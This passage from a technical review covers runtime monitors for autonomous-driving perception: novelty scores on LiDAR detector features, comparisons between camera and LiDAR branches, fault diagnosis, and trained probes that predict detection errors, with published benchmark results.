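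Researchers have scored objects this way for camera detectors and, more recently, for LiDAR detectors. Huang and colleagues (2022) took object features from the LiDAR detector PointPillars and compared the Mahalanobis distance with two other novelty scores. For the test, they pasted unfamiliar objects from other datasets and a simulator into recorded scenes. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting What Matters* that the pasted points differ in intensity from the points around them, so a monitor may react to the pasting rather than to the object. Kösel and colleagues (2024) avoided this by treating rare object types in nuScenes as unknown, which the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes as a way to make the tests more faithful. Kösel and colleagues then resized known objects at random to create artificial unknown ones, and trained a small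 classifier to tell the two apart.

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, dropped the artificial objects. Their method starts from a frozen CenterPoint detector and passes its late BEV map through two small trainable convolution layers. For each detected box it takes the feature vector at the centre, mixes in 10% of a summary of the whole scene, and attaches an encoding of the box's position, size and orientation. A linear layer converts the result into a vector $v$ in the space of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions that also turns sentences into vectors. During training, $v$ has to match the vector for a sentence that names the object's class, in some cases with its position and size. At run time the monitor compares $v$ with one stored vector $t_k$ per known class:

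$$s = \lVert v \rVert \cdot \max_k \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t_k \rVert}$$

A low $s$ indicates an unknown object. The length of $v$ cancels, so the score is the largest projection of $v$ onto a class direction. Kösel and colleagues found that the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily when only angles were compared, which agrees with Liu and Qin's observation about the length of familiar features.

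The test treated nine nuScenes object types as unknown, none of which appeared in the training scenes. One version of CenterPoint groups LiDAR points into small boxes (voxels), and the other groups them into vertical columns (pillars). The table's last column shows how many unknown objects pass as known when the threshold is set so that 95% of known objects pass.

| Detector version | Score | AUROC | Unknown objects accepted |
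|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Detector's own class probability | 0.889 | 44.6% |
| Voxel | Classifier trained on resized objects | 0.890 | 37.0% |
| Voxel | ALOOD | 0.902 | 37.3% |
| Pillar | Detector's own class probability | 0.904 | 46.0% |
| Pillar | Classifier trained on resized objects | 0.842 | 66.7% |
| Pillar | ALOOD | 0.912 | 38.8% |

*ALOOD* is more consistent across the two detectors than the classifier trained on resized objects. Its advantage over the detector's own class probability is modest, about 0.01 in AUROC and seven percentage points in the last column. The box encoding contributed as much as any other component. Without it, 46.4% of unknown objects passed the monitor on the voxel version, so much of the signal comes from an object's size and position. At this threshold the monitor also flags 5% of known objects, an average of one false alarm per frame in a scene with twenty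 known objects.

All of these object-level scores require a box, so if the detector outputs nothing for the overturned truck, there is no vector to score. A monitor could instead score every cell of the BEV grid. For a Mahalanobis distance on 100 channels, this takes about 1.3 billion multiplications per frame, which a graphics processor can handle. False alarms are a bigger problem. With 129,600 cells, even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would flag about 130 cells in every normal frame, so the monitor would have to look for clusters of flagged cells.

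### Two alternatives to scoring the detector's features

Taha and colleagues retrain a fusion network, a modified BEVFusion with one front camera and a LiDAR, to sort all objects into harmful and harmless. They do not compute a novelty score. An object counts as harmful if it overlaps a zone ahead of the car, whose length is the distance the car covers in two seconds plus a minimum gap. The network also receives the car's speed and steering angle as inputs. They trained it on about 34,000 frames from the driving simulator CARLA.

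Overall mAP was 0.72 on 6,351 test frames with eleven new object types, such as barrels, mailboxes and hay bales, compared with 0.81 on validation data with only familiar objects. When every box without a matching object counted as an error, mAP was 0.65 for new objects in the danger zone and 0.35 for new harmless objects. The score for harmless objects was low mainly because the network also drew boxes on background structures.

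The score for new objects in the danger zone is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. More than half of the objects in the training data were static, so a new barrel was probably less unusual for this network than for one trained only on road users. All the data are simulated. Because Taha and colleagues report mAP but not AUROC, their results can't be compared with those of *ALOOD*. Their method also changes the network, so it can't serve as a separate monitor for an existing one.

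*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) monitors a later stage, the tracked objects that a LiDAR system produces. Each object is a short series of positions, speeds and headings. A separate encoder learns to represent these series by predicting the representations of hidden time steps, which requires no labels. Standard novelty detection methods then score the resulting 32-number vectors.

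Fertig and colleagues created anomalies by adding an error of about 5 m/s to an object's speed at one time step. The best method on the learned vectors reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the best method on the unprocessed series. It caught 23% of the anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 53% at 5%. Learned features clearly helped, but they may not have been necessary. Time steps are half a second apart, so the error implies an acceleration of around 10 m/s² and then the same in the opposite direction. A simple limit on plausible acceleration might catch many of these cases, but the comparison did not include one. Tracks also had to contain at least eight time steps, or 3.5 seconds, which is too long to wait when an object has just appeared ahead. The delay does no harm for the use Fertig and colleagues intend, which is later analysis by the manufacturer.

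### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

Every score so far is a function of the latent features. Suppose the first part of the network, $\Phi$, gives a new object and a known one the same features. Then for any score $s$,

$$\Phi(x_{new}) = \Phi(x_{known}) \;\Rightarrow\; s(\Phi(x_{new})) = s(\Phi(x_{known}))$$

and no formula or threshold can separate them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and makes the same point about densities: if unfamiliar inputs land on top of familiar features, they receive the same density.

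Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for recording differences that don't help it separate the known classes or place their boxes. If height and width are enough to tell pedestrians from cars, a mailbox as tall and narrow as a person can end up with a pedestrian's features, and the network may then report a pedestrian with high confidence. The network's layers can easily lose such differences. A layer that turns 256 numbers into 128 weighted sums leaves at least 128 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. The usual non-linear function then sets every negative value to zero, which removes more information.

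Late in training, the features of each class also contract towards the class mean, a process known as neural collapse. Whether this helps monitoring is open to dispute. *MahaVar* and Liu and Qin use the regular arrangement of the contracted classes to detect unfamiliar inputs, and tight clusters leave more empty space where such inputs can stand out. But contraction also removes the detail within a class that would distinguish the mailbox from a person.

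*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes a related loss of information in networks trained on a single domain. Because every training example comes from that domain, the learned features can omit what distinguishes it from others, and data from other domains can then look normal. Similarly, the features of a driving network trained with one LiDAR model might not reflect a switch to a sensor with different characteristics. The paper reports that using features from a network pretrained on broader data sharply reduced the problem for nearby domains, with 0.4% of out-of-domain samples accepted when 95% of in-domain samples were accepted.

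Each remedy has drawbacks. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* constrains the feature space during training to keep different inputs apart, and in its illustration the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs no longer overlap. This requires retraining the perception network and repeating its tests. Reading an earlier layer, where less information has been lost, is simpler, but early features also respond to harmless changes in light or texture. A separate pretrained network would have different blind spots from the detector's, but it would share the limits of any monitor that looks only at the input.

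A monitor that scores internal features cannot distinguish a mailbox from a pedestrian if the network maps both to the same features. Training the monitor on labelled examples of failure does not solve this problem, because its score still depends only on those features. A fusion network, however, processes the mailbox through separate camera and LiDAR branches, so the camera features may still differ from a pedestrian's even where the LiDAR features do not.

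## Checking whether the sensors' representations agree

A monitor can catch an object like the mailbox by comparing the camera and LiDAR branches, but it has to read each branch separately because merging them can hide a conflict.

### How merging hides a fault

An illustrative example with one number per branch shows the effect. Let $c$ be the camera feature and $l$ the LiDAR feature for one patch of road. On normal data both have mean 0 and variance 1, and because they describe the same road, their correlation is 0.9. The network merges them with fixed weights, $m = 0.2\,c + 0.8\,l$. The variances of the merged feature and of the difference between the branches are

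$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 + 2(0.2)(0.8)(0.9) = 0.968$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(c - l) = 1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$$

which gives standard deviations of 0.98 and 0.45. Now suppose that dirt on the lens adds 5 to $c$. The merged feature rises by 1.0, or about 1.0 standard deviations, and roughly a third of normal frames lie at least that far from the mean. The difference rises by 5, or 11.2 standard deviations.

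The table gives the shift that each fault causes, in standard deviations of the quantity in that column.

| Fault | Camera feature | LiDAR feature | Merged feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera +5 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| Camera +2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| LiDAR +5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Both +5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0 |

With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, the merged feature triggers an alarm only when a camera fault reaches about 15, whereas the difference triggers one at 1.3. A novelty score on the camera branch alone would catch the fault of 5 but miss the fault of 2. When both branches shift together, the fault is clear in the merged feature but does not appear in the difference.

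The Mahalanobis distance on the unmerged pair $(c, l)$ detects all four faults, with values of 11.5, 4.6, 11.5 and 5.1 against a 99% limit of 3.0. It is the best option when there are few features. With hundreds of features per branch, the joint covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate, and a single distance doesn't indicate which sensor is at fault.

In this linear example, a fault that barely changes the merged feature also barely changes the boxes. But a vehicle whose camera has silently failed has lost its backup, so nothing will correct the next LiDAR fault. Real merging layers also output many combinations of the two branches, and some of them may carry the fault to the head even though a monitor's averaged summary of the merged grid hardly changes.

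### Comparing the features directly

Subtraction worked in the example because $c$ and $l$ measured the same thing on the same scale. In a real network the seventh camera channel and the seventh LiDAR channel have unrelated meanings. The monitor therefore needs two projections, $A$ and $B$, that bring the features into a common space:

$$s(\text{cell}) = \lVert A f_{cam} - B f_{lid} \rVert^2$$

Engineers freeze the perception network, record both grids on normal drives with healthy, well-calibrated sensors, and fit $A$ and $B$ so that the two projections of the same cell match. Without a further condition, the best fit sets both projections to zero, since they then match everywhere. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, avoids this by requiring every projected feature to have variance 1. Contrastive training avoids it by also pushing the projections of different cells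 apart. Neither method needs labels. With 100 channels per branch and 32 projected features, the comparison takes 6,400 multiplications per cell, or about 830 million for the 360 by 360 grid.

The benefit depends on how well one sensor predicts the other. For correlation $\rho$, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, so a camera fault of 5 appears as 11.2 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9, 5.0 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0. Below 0.5, subtracting the LiDAR feature makes detection worse than using the camera feature alone, because it adds the LiDAR's own variation. Predicting the camera feature from the LiDAR feature and scoring the error, $c - \rho l$, never makes the fault appear smaller than it does in the camera feature alone. At the same correlations, the fault appears as 11.5, 5.8 and 5.0 standard deviations.

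*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score that needs no projections. The method stacks the features from all inputs, computes their covariance matrix on training data, and measures a Mahalanobis distance only along the directions in which normal data vary least, which together account for under 0.5% of the variance. In the two-number example, the direction of least variance is exactly $c - l$, which PCA compression would discard. In a large network, though, some low-variance directions will lie within one branch, so distance along them won't measure agreement between sensors.

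### Comparing predictions from each branch

Predictions are easier to compare than features because they share units. Each branch gets a small head of its own, which outputs a probability for every class. The disagreement between two heads is then

$$\lVert p^{1} - p^{2} \rVert_1 = \sum_k \lvert p^{1}_k - p^{2}_k \rvert$$

This ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with nothing in common.

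Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MultiOOD*, tested the idea on action recognition, which means naming what people do in short videos. Their benchmark contains over 85,000 clips from five datasets. The network receives the video, its optical flow (a map of how each pixel moves between frames) and, for some datasets, the sound. In the harder tests, they trained on some of a dataset's classes and treated the rest as unfamiliar. On HMDB51, which has 51 actions, the video and flow predictions differed by 0.63 on average for familiar clips and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones, meaning that the two heads placed about 32% and 71% of their probability differently. Across datasets, a larger gap went with better detection of unfamiliar clips.

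Despite that gap in the averages, disagreement by itself is a poor alarm. Doorenbos and colleagues used it as a score on networks trained with Dong's method and called it a weak indicator. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar clips that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar clips through. FPR95 was 10 and 16 percentage points higher for plain disagreement than for a score that also uses the fused prediction. A disagreement of 0.63 on familiar clips is already large, so familiar and unfamiliar clips can overlap heavily even if their averages are far apart. The later test also used Kinetics-600, which is harder than HMDB51 and has far more classes.

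The extra heads need labelled data. Dong and colleagues train them together with the whole network. For a vehicle, that would mean repeating the perception tests. Engineers can also add the heads to a finished network. When Doorenbos and colleagues did this and fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the training data), FPR95 on HMDB51 was 34.2%, compared with 33.8% when the heads were trained from the start.

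In a driving network, each head could output a map of class probabilities over the ground grid, and the monitor would compare the maps cell by cell. The existing fused head can't replace these heads by running with one input blanked out, because a network such as BEVFusion detects almost nothing without LiDAR.

### Removing a branch and reading the fusion weights

The same weakness limits another comparison, in which the monitor replaces one branch's features with zeros or their training average and measures how far the output moves:

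$$\Delta_{cam} = D\big(\,h(f_{cam}, f_{lid}),\; h(\bar f_{cam}, f_{lid})\,\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the merging layers and the head, $\bar f_{cam}$ is the replacement and $D$ is any distance between outputs. The method requires no new parts, and the encoders, which are computationally heavy, run only once. The merging layers and head have to run again for each sensor, although checking only every fifth or tenth frame would reduce the computation. In the one-number example, removing the camera changes $m$ by $0.2\,c$, and the fault of 5 shifts that quantity by five of its standard deviations. The method is therefore as sensitive as the camera feature alone and less sensitive than the difference, but it measures the effect on the output.

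Comparing the network's output with and without the camera makes more sense if the network was trained with sensors dropped at random. If it never trained with a sensor missing, a large change is hard to interpret, because removing the camera can severely degrade the output even in healthy frames. Even with random dropping in training, a small change may mean that the sensors agree or that the network is ignoring the camera.

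Reading fusion weights takes almost no computation, but only some designs compute them for each frame. Plain concatenation applies the same learned weights to every frame, so they carry no information about the current one. Attention weights do change, but the usual formula forces them to add up to 1, so if every camera cell is corrupted, they still divide the full attention among bad cells. Gates that can reduce a whole sensor's contribution are more informative, as is the routing weight in the detector Grace-BEV, but a gate may also close because the other sensor is sufficient.

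| Comparison | Added parts | Training | Extra work per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch features | Two projections | Normal recordings, no labels | About 0.8 billion multiplications for the full grid |
| Branch predictions | One head per branch | Labelled data | One run of each head |
| Branch removal | None | Useful only if the network trained with sensors missing | Merging layers and head again for each sensor |
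| Fusion weights | None | None beyond learning their normal range | Almost none |

### Training a network to disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Most research in this area changes the network's training and leaves the run-time score alone. Dong and colleagues introduced Agree-to-Disagree, which rewards the two heads for agreeing on the correct class and differing on all others. For each training clip they remove the correct class from both predictions and maximise the Hellinger distance between what remains:

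$$D(\bar p^{1}, \bar p^{2}) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\sqrt{\bar p^{1}_k} - \sqrt{\bar p^{2}_k}\right)^2}$$

An unfamiliar clip has no correct class for the predictions to agree on, so they diverge. Dong and colleagues also create artificial unfamiliar examples by blending features from neighbouring classes. On HMDB51, with a standard score computed from the fused output, FPR95 fell from 43.4% to 39.2% with Agree-to-Disagree and to 36.4% with the blended examples. Using two inputs instead of one helped more, since FPR95 with the same score was 64.1% for a network that used only video and 71.5% for one that used only flow.

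In another experiment in *MultiOOD*, training the branches to imitate each other raised FPR95 from 43.4% to 53.8%, and forcing their features to have similar lengths raised it to 55.6%. Contrastive training lowered it to 39.7%. Pushing the branches to agree may remove the differences a monitor needs, which is a reason to align their features in separate projections outside the perception network.

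Dynamic Prototype Updating, a method that Li, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *DPU*, introduced, refines Agree-to-Disagree. They observe that pushing the heads apart equally for every example confuses the network on typical members of a class. They keep a running average, or prototype, of each class's features, and multiply the push by a factor proportional to

$$1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(F \cdot P)$$

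where $F$ is the clip's video feature and $P$ the prototype of its class. A typical clip with $F \cdot P = 3$ gets a factor of 0.05, and an unusual one with $F \cdot P = 0$ gets 0.5. On HMDB51, FPR95 was 35.1%, slightly below the 36.4% for Agree-to-Disagree with blended examples, and accuracy on familiar classes rose from 90.0% to 92.2%.

Some of the larger published gains were not reproduced. With HMDB51 as the familiar data and Kinetics-600 as the unfamiliar, Li and colleagues reported that only 0.01% of unfamiliar clips passed. Doorenbos and colleagues repeated the training three times with the official code and the same type of score, and got 8.5%. For a different score, their average over four unfamiliar datasets was 16.9%, close to the published 17.1%. Results from one training run on one pair of datasets therefore deserve caution.

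### Results with cameras and LiDAR

Action recognition differs from driving in several ways. Optical flow is calculated from the video, so the two inputs are not separate sensors, and a dirty lens would degrade both. Each clip has one label, while a street scene may contain twenty objects. The tests also use unfamiliar actions rather than sensor faults. The closest Dong and colleagues came to testing a sensor fault was removing one input completely. AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.865 without flow and to 0.772 without video. A missing input is the easiest fault to detect by other means, and removing one provides little evidence about fog or miscalibration.

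*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant driving evidence. Its network merges features from one camera and a LiDAR and assigns a class to every LiDAR point. During training, Feature Mixing swaps ten randomly chosen channels between the camera and LiDAR features. The mixed features have the right format but break the usual relation between the sensors, and training penalises the network for making confident predictions from them. Swapping takes 13 milliseconds for a full feature map, compared with 4.8 seconds for Dong's blending method.

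For testing, they created CARLA-OOD, a set of 245 simulated camera and LiDAR samples with 34 kinds of object that were not in the training data, across five maps and six weather conditions. They also used two real datasets, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, treating all vehicles as unknown. The table shows AUROC for single points, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Training | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | CARLA-OOD |
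|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.870 (53%) | 0.826 (48%) | 0.572 (99%) |
| Agree-to-Disagree | 0.911 (49%) | 0.834 (44%) | 0.642 (98%) |
| Feature Mixing | 0.915 (38%) | 0.868 (40%) | 0.930 (26%) |
| Both | 0.928 (32%) | 0.876 (33%) | 0.934 (26%) |

CARLA-OOD is the closest of the three tests to encountering a new object on the road. Liu and colleagues warn that the vehicles in the real datasets were still present during training, without labels, so the network may have learned something about them. On CARLA-OOD, encouraging disagreement between the sensors helped little by itself, while Feature Mixing raised AUROC from near chance to 0.93. But precision averaged over all levels of recall was only 0.33, so on average about two out of three flagged points belonged to familiar things. A vehicle would have to group points into objects before acting on them.

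The success of Feature Mixing is also weak evidence that comparing sensors helps, because at run time the monitor uses only the confidence of the fused prediction. A version that swaps channels between two halves of a single video feature also lowered FPR95 on HMDB51, from 64.1% to 57.3%. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the network to be less confident about unusual features, whether or not they come from mixing sensors.

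### Checking whether the merging step behaves as usual

Doorenbos and colleagues point out that earlier methods use the relation between inputs only in training, and then apply a score made for a single input. Their detector uses the relation at run time. They noticed that on familiar data a weighted sum of the separate predictions closely reproduces the fused one. For each class $k$ they fit the weights on held-out familiar data,

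$$\bar z_k = w_{0,k} + \sum_m w_{m,k}\, z^{(m)}_k$$

where $z^{(m)}_k$ is the raw class score, or logit, from the head for input $m$. The monitor then measures how far the actual fused logits $z^{(f)}$ depart from this estimate, after converting both to probabilities:

$$s = \lVert \mathrm{softmax}(\bar z) - \mathrm{softmax}(z^{(f)}) \rVert_2$$

A detector with two sensors and ten classes would need only 30 fitted numbers. The estimate correlated with the fused logits at about 0.998 in networks that merge the sensors' data at the end, and at 0.92 to 0.98 in networks that merge it earlier through attention.

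Suppose the weights for "pedestrian" are 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for the LiDAR, with $w_0 = 0$. At dusk the camera logit is 1 and the LiDAR logit is 3, so the estimated fused logit is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$. The monitor would flag an actual fused logit of −1 but not one of 2.1, even though the sensors disagree in both cases. It therefore doesn't flag ordinary disagreement that the network resolves in its usual way.

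The full detector combines $s$ with the low-variance feature score, here called $r$, as if they were logits for an extra class of unfamiliar inputs:

$$g = \frac{e^{s'} + e^{r'}}{\sum_k e^{z^{(f)}_k} + e^{s'} + e^{r'}}$$

The primes mark scores rescaled to the range of the ordinary logits. With Kinetics-600 as the familiar data, an average of 39.7% of clips from four other datasets passed, compared with 45.9% for the best standard score on the same network. On the harder tests, where familiar and unfamiliar classes come from the same dataset, the averages were 43.1% and 44.8%, respectively. Total run time was about 1% longer than with the simplest standard score.

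Most of that improvement comes from the low-variance feature score. In two Kinetics-600 tests, the detector without $s$ let through 64.8% and 41.7% of unfamiliar clips, and adding $s$ lowered these rates to 64.0% and 41.6%. These results favour comparing features over comparing predictions, at least for unfamiliar actions.

A more basic problem is that $s$ can miss sensor faults. If the fused logit is exactly a weighted sum of the branch logits, a camera fault changes the estimate and the fused logit by the same amount, and $s$ stays at zero however bad the fault is. This is more likely when the estimate fits the fused logit closely on familiar data. Doorenbos and colleagues did not test faults. Their one experiment outside action recognition used colour and depth images of household objects, where AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.982.

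### Comparing finished detections

A simpler check runs separate camera and LiDAR detectors, matches their boxes by position, and flags any box without a match. Engineers can read the result directly, and the check doesn't depend on the fusion network. It takes the most computing time because it needs two nearly complete detectors, or at least a full detection head on each branch.

Comparing boxes is particularly useful for diagnosing misalignment. If the camera has rotated by one degree, matched boxes will all be offset in the same direction, by about 0.35 m at 20 m and 0.9 m at 50 m. A latent comparison would also show an unusual distance between features, but it wouldn't identify the cause or give the size of the offset in metres.

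Unmatched boxes, however, are common in normal driving. If the camera detector independently misses 10% of the objects the LiDAR detector finds, 88% of frames with twenty such objects contain at least one mismatch. Engineers can restrict the check to nearby objects in the vehicle's path and require a mismatch to last for several frames. Requiring several frames helps less than it would if misses were independent between frames, because a camera detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Latent features can preserve weak evidence of such a pedestrian even if no box appears, so checks on latent features and checks on boxes find different errors.

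### Inferring which part failed

A mismatch between a camera and a LiDAR shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. Diagnostic graphs address this by treating each comparison as a test that links the parts it depends on. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone applied them to vehicle perception in 2022, with versions based on fixed rules, probabilities and a trained network.

Suppose a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each have their own detector, and three tests compare them in pairs. If the camera disagrees with both of the others while the LiDAR and the radar agree, a single camera fault would explain the pattern, but so would the LiDAR and the radar both being wrong in the same way. With only a camera and a LiDAR, there is one test, and a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is faulty. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien proved more generally that when computers test one another,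 identifying up to $t$ faulty units takes at least $2t+1$ units in all.

Perception tests also give wrong results, so probabilities are more realistic than fixed rules. Suppose each sensor is faulty in 1% of frames, independently of the others. Suppose also that a test fails 5% of the time if both of its sensors are healthy, 95% if exactly one is faulty, and 50% if both are faulty. For the pattern above, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 78% that the camera is at fault and 21% that nothing is wrong and two tests failed by chance. A vehicle might slow down on that evidence, but it shouldn't switch off the camera permanently.

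Latent scores can serve as tests in such a graph. In the masking example, an unusual camera feature, a normal LiDAR feature and a large difference between the two suggest a camera fault, even with no third sensor. This works only if the graph includes every shared dependency. In BEVFusion, LiDAR points help to estimate depth for the camera branch, so a LiDAR fault can make both branches look unusual. Without that link in the graph, the diagnosis would be a fault in the camera or in both sensors.

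### Disagreement without a fault

Healthy sensors often disagree because they measure different things. A laser pulse may pass through a shop window that the camera records as a surface full of reflections. At night the LiDAR works normally while unlit parts of the camera image contain almost no information. A roof-mounted LiDAR can detect a child behind a parked car when a lower camera can't. In each case the disagreement is real, but the combined system may be working as designed.

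Suppose darkness lowers the correlation in the one-number example from 0.9 to 0.3. The standard deviation of the difference rises from 0.45 to 1.18. A limit set in daylight, at three standard deviations or 1.34, would then flag about 26% of normal night frames. Separate limits for day and night avoid most of these false alarms, but the night limit is 3.55, so a camera fault has to be more than twice as large before the monitor detects it. Distance also lowers the correlation, since few laser pulses reach a car 50 m away. Even with limits for each lighting condition and range, the monitor is therefore least sensitive where one sensor works poorly and the vehicle depends on the other.

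Calibration drift is a true fault, but a comparison may report it too early or never. A cell-by-cell comparison would detect even a one-degree rotation, but many of these alarms would be unnecessary for a network that tolerates misalignment as well as TransFusion does. Averaging the features over the whole grid may miss the drift, because shifting evidence by a few cells hardly changes the average. A monitor that keeps updating its reference from recent drives also misses slow drift, since each day's small error becomes part of the next day's reference. A fixed reference from a freshly calibrated vehicle avoids this buildup.

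### Agreement on a wrong result

Comparison fails completely when a fault moves both branches in the same way, as in the last row of the masking table. It can also miss a fault that moves them by similar amounts. If the camera feature shifts by 5 and the LiDAR feature by 4, the difference is 2.2 standard deviations, below the usual limit. Safety engineers call a single event that affects both sensors a common-cause failure. Fog and heavy snow degrade both sensors, although not necessarily in matching ways. An error in the vehicle's shared clock can delay both by the same amount, so their representations agree but place objects where they were a moment ago.

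Even with perfect sensors, both branches can miss the same object because they learn from the same labels and scenes. If the annotators left out pedestrians behind railings, both branches may ignore a person there, and if every truck in the data stood upright, both may ignore an overturned one. In either case, their predictions will agree. Adding a radar branch trained on the same labels would not help. A novelty score on each branch still might if at least one encoder gives the object unusual features, because the score does not depend on the branches disagreeing.

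## Training a monitor to predict perception errors

Novelty scores and sensor comparisons detect errors only indirectly, so they can flag harmless frames and miss errors. Engineers who have labelled recordings can train a monitor on the errors themselves. They freeze the perception network, run it on the recordings, compare its output with the labels, and mark each frame as an error ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$). A small second network $g$, often called a probe, then learns to predict the mark from the latent features $z$. On the road, where there are no labels, $g(z)$ is the monitor's score.

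The approach is older than deep learning. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces it to a classifier that labeled the results of a pose-estimation program as right or wrong. Later monitors predicted a detector's mAP over a window of frames, or searched its feature maps for objects it had missed.

Errors are usually the minority, so engineers often give them more weight in training:

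$$L = -\,w\,y\,\log g(z) - (1-y)\log\big(1-g(z)\big), \qquad w = \frac{n_0}{n_1}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of error-free and error frames. With 3,040 errors in 22,507 frames, $w$ is 6.4. The weight distorts the output, however. For a frame with a true error probability $p$, the ideal output is $wp/(wp+1-p)$, so a frame with the average risk of 13.5% gets a score of 0.5. The score can rank frames, but it isn't a probability until someone recalibrates it.

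A perception network also tends to make fewer errors on frames it was trained on, so a monitor trained on those frames has fewer mistakes to learn from. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) avoids this by training the monitor on images that the detector has never processed.

### Defining an error

The label determines what the monitor learns. TRIM, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, considers only road users in a corridor extending 50 m in front of the car and 5.5 m to either side. A frame counts as an error if at least one of them has no predicted box of the right class within 3 m of its centre. The corridor covers about 5% of the BEV grid described earlier, which is why only 15% of test frames are errors. In a busy scene, a rule covering every object would mark most frames as errors.

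Within the corridor, a parked car 48 m ahead counts as much as a cyclist at 8 m. A pedestrian counts as found even if the detector places them 2.5 m too far to the side, which could put them on the pavement instead of in the lane. An object also counts as found if its box has a confidence of only 0.1, although later software might discard that box. False boxes don't count, even if they would make the car brake.

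A label based on each frame's mAP hides individual misses through averaging. If a detector finds nine of ten cars and the only pedestrian, with no false boxes, the frame's mAP is about 0.95. The frame would pass most thresholds even if the missing car were directly ahead.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on the error cut-off that defines a failure. For LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network from the earlier novelty tests, Advani and colleagues raised the limit on average lane error from 0.3 to 0.75 m. The share of failing frames fell from 80% to 14%, and the AUROC of the same monitor, left unchanged, ranged from 0.70 to 0.78.

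### Using several LiDAR frames

TRIM reads three layers of a frozen CenterPoint detector, an early one with 128 channels and a middle and a late one with 256 each. It summarizes each channel with the five statistics described earlier. A temporal network processes the summaries of several successive frames, usually four, recorded half a second apart. A linear layer reduces each frame's summary to 128 numbers, two convolutions combine the results over time using only current and past frames, and a final layer outputs the score.

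Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 560 nuScenes scenes, chose its settings on another 140, and tested it on the 150 official validation scenes. The test set has 6,019 frames, of which 918 are errors. The table gives averages over three training runs for the trained monitors.

| Monitor | Layers | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest box confidence, inverted | None | 0.436 | 95.7% |
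| Same, averaged over four frames | None | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance to 50 nearest neighbours | All three | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained, one frame | All three | 0.679 | 82.6% |
| Trained, four frames | All three | 0.692 | 82.7% |
| Trained, one frame | Early and middle | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained, four frames | Early and middle | 0.704 | 75.9% |

A monitor trained on errors clearly outperforms the nearest-neighbour score on the same features. Using several frames brings a smaller and less certain benefit. With all three layers, the false-alarm rate at 95% recall is no lower with four frames than with one, although eight frames lower it to 77.4%. AUROC barely changes between two frames and eight.

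The choice of layers matters at least as much. The middle layer alone reaches an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.661 for the early layer and 0.637 for the late one. Adding the late layer to the other two lowers the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. LiDAR points are sparse, so the coarser late features may have lost the few points that belonged to a missed object.

The best version's AUROC varied by only about 0.003 between training runs, but that does not show how much it would vary with other scenes. It scored 0.736 on the 140 scenes used to choose settings and 0.704 on the test scenes, a gap larger than the 0.018 gained from using several frames. The single-frame and four-frame monitors ran on the same test scenes, so their comparison is more reliable than that gap suggests, but Yatbaz and colleagues give no interval for the difference across scenes.

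They also trained versions of the monitor to predict errors in later frames. AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. A detector that misses a car now will often still miss it half a second later, so these scores don't establish that the monitor can warn of new errors. Demonstrating that would require testing only frames in which a new error is about to begin.

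The temporal network takes 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract and summarise the features. Its false alarm rate is 24% at 50% recall, 50% at 80% and 64% at 90%. These rates are far too high to rely on the network alone, so Yatbaz and colleagues propose it as one source of evidence among several.

The confidence baseline performed below chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because error frames contain more objects, so the highest confidence score in those frames tends to be higher. If so, counting the detector's boxes might predict errors, since each additional object is another one the detector could miss. The comparison did not include a box count or any other trained monitor of the detector's output, so it can't show that reading internal features was necessary.

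### Combining layers in camera detectors

Layer Feature Attention, the method in *LFA*, applies the same idea to single camera images. It averages each channel at four depths of the detector and projects the results to four vectors of equal length. An attention layer similar to the one described for fusion then learns how to weight them. Keser and Knoll tested the method with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger driving image dataset with more varied weather and light. A frame counts as an error if any labelled vehicle or person has no predicted box of the right class with at least 50% overlap.

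| Detector | Dataset | Output confidences | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR | BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

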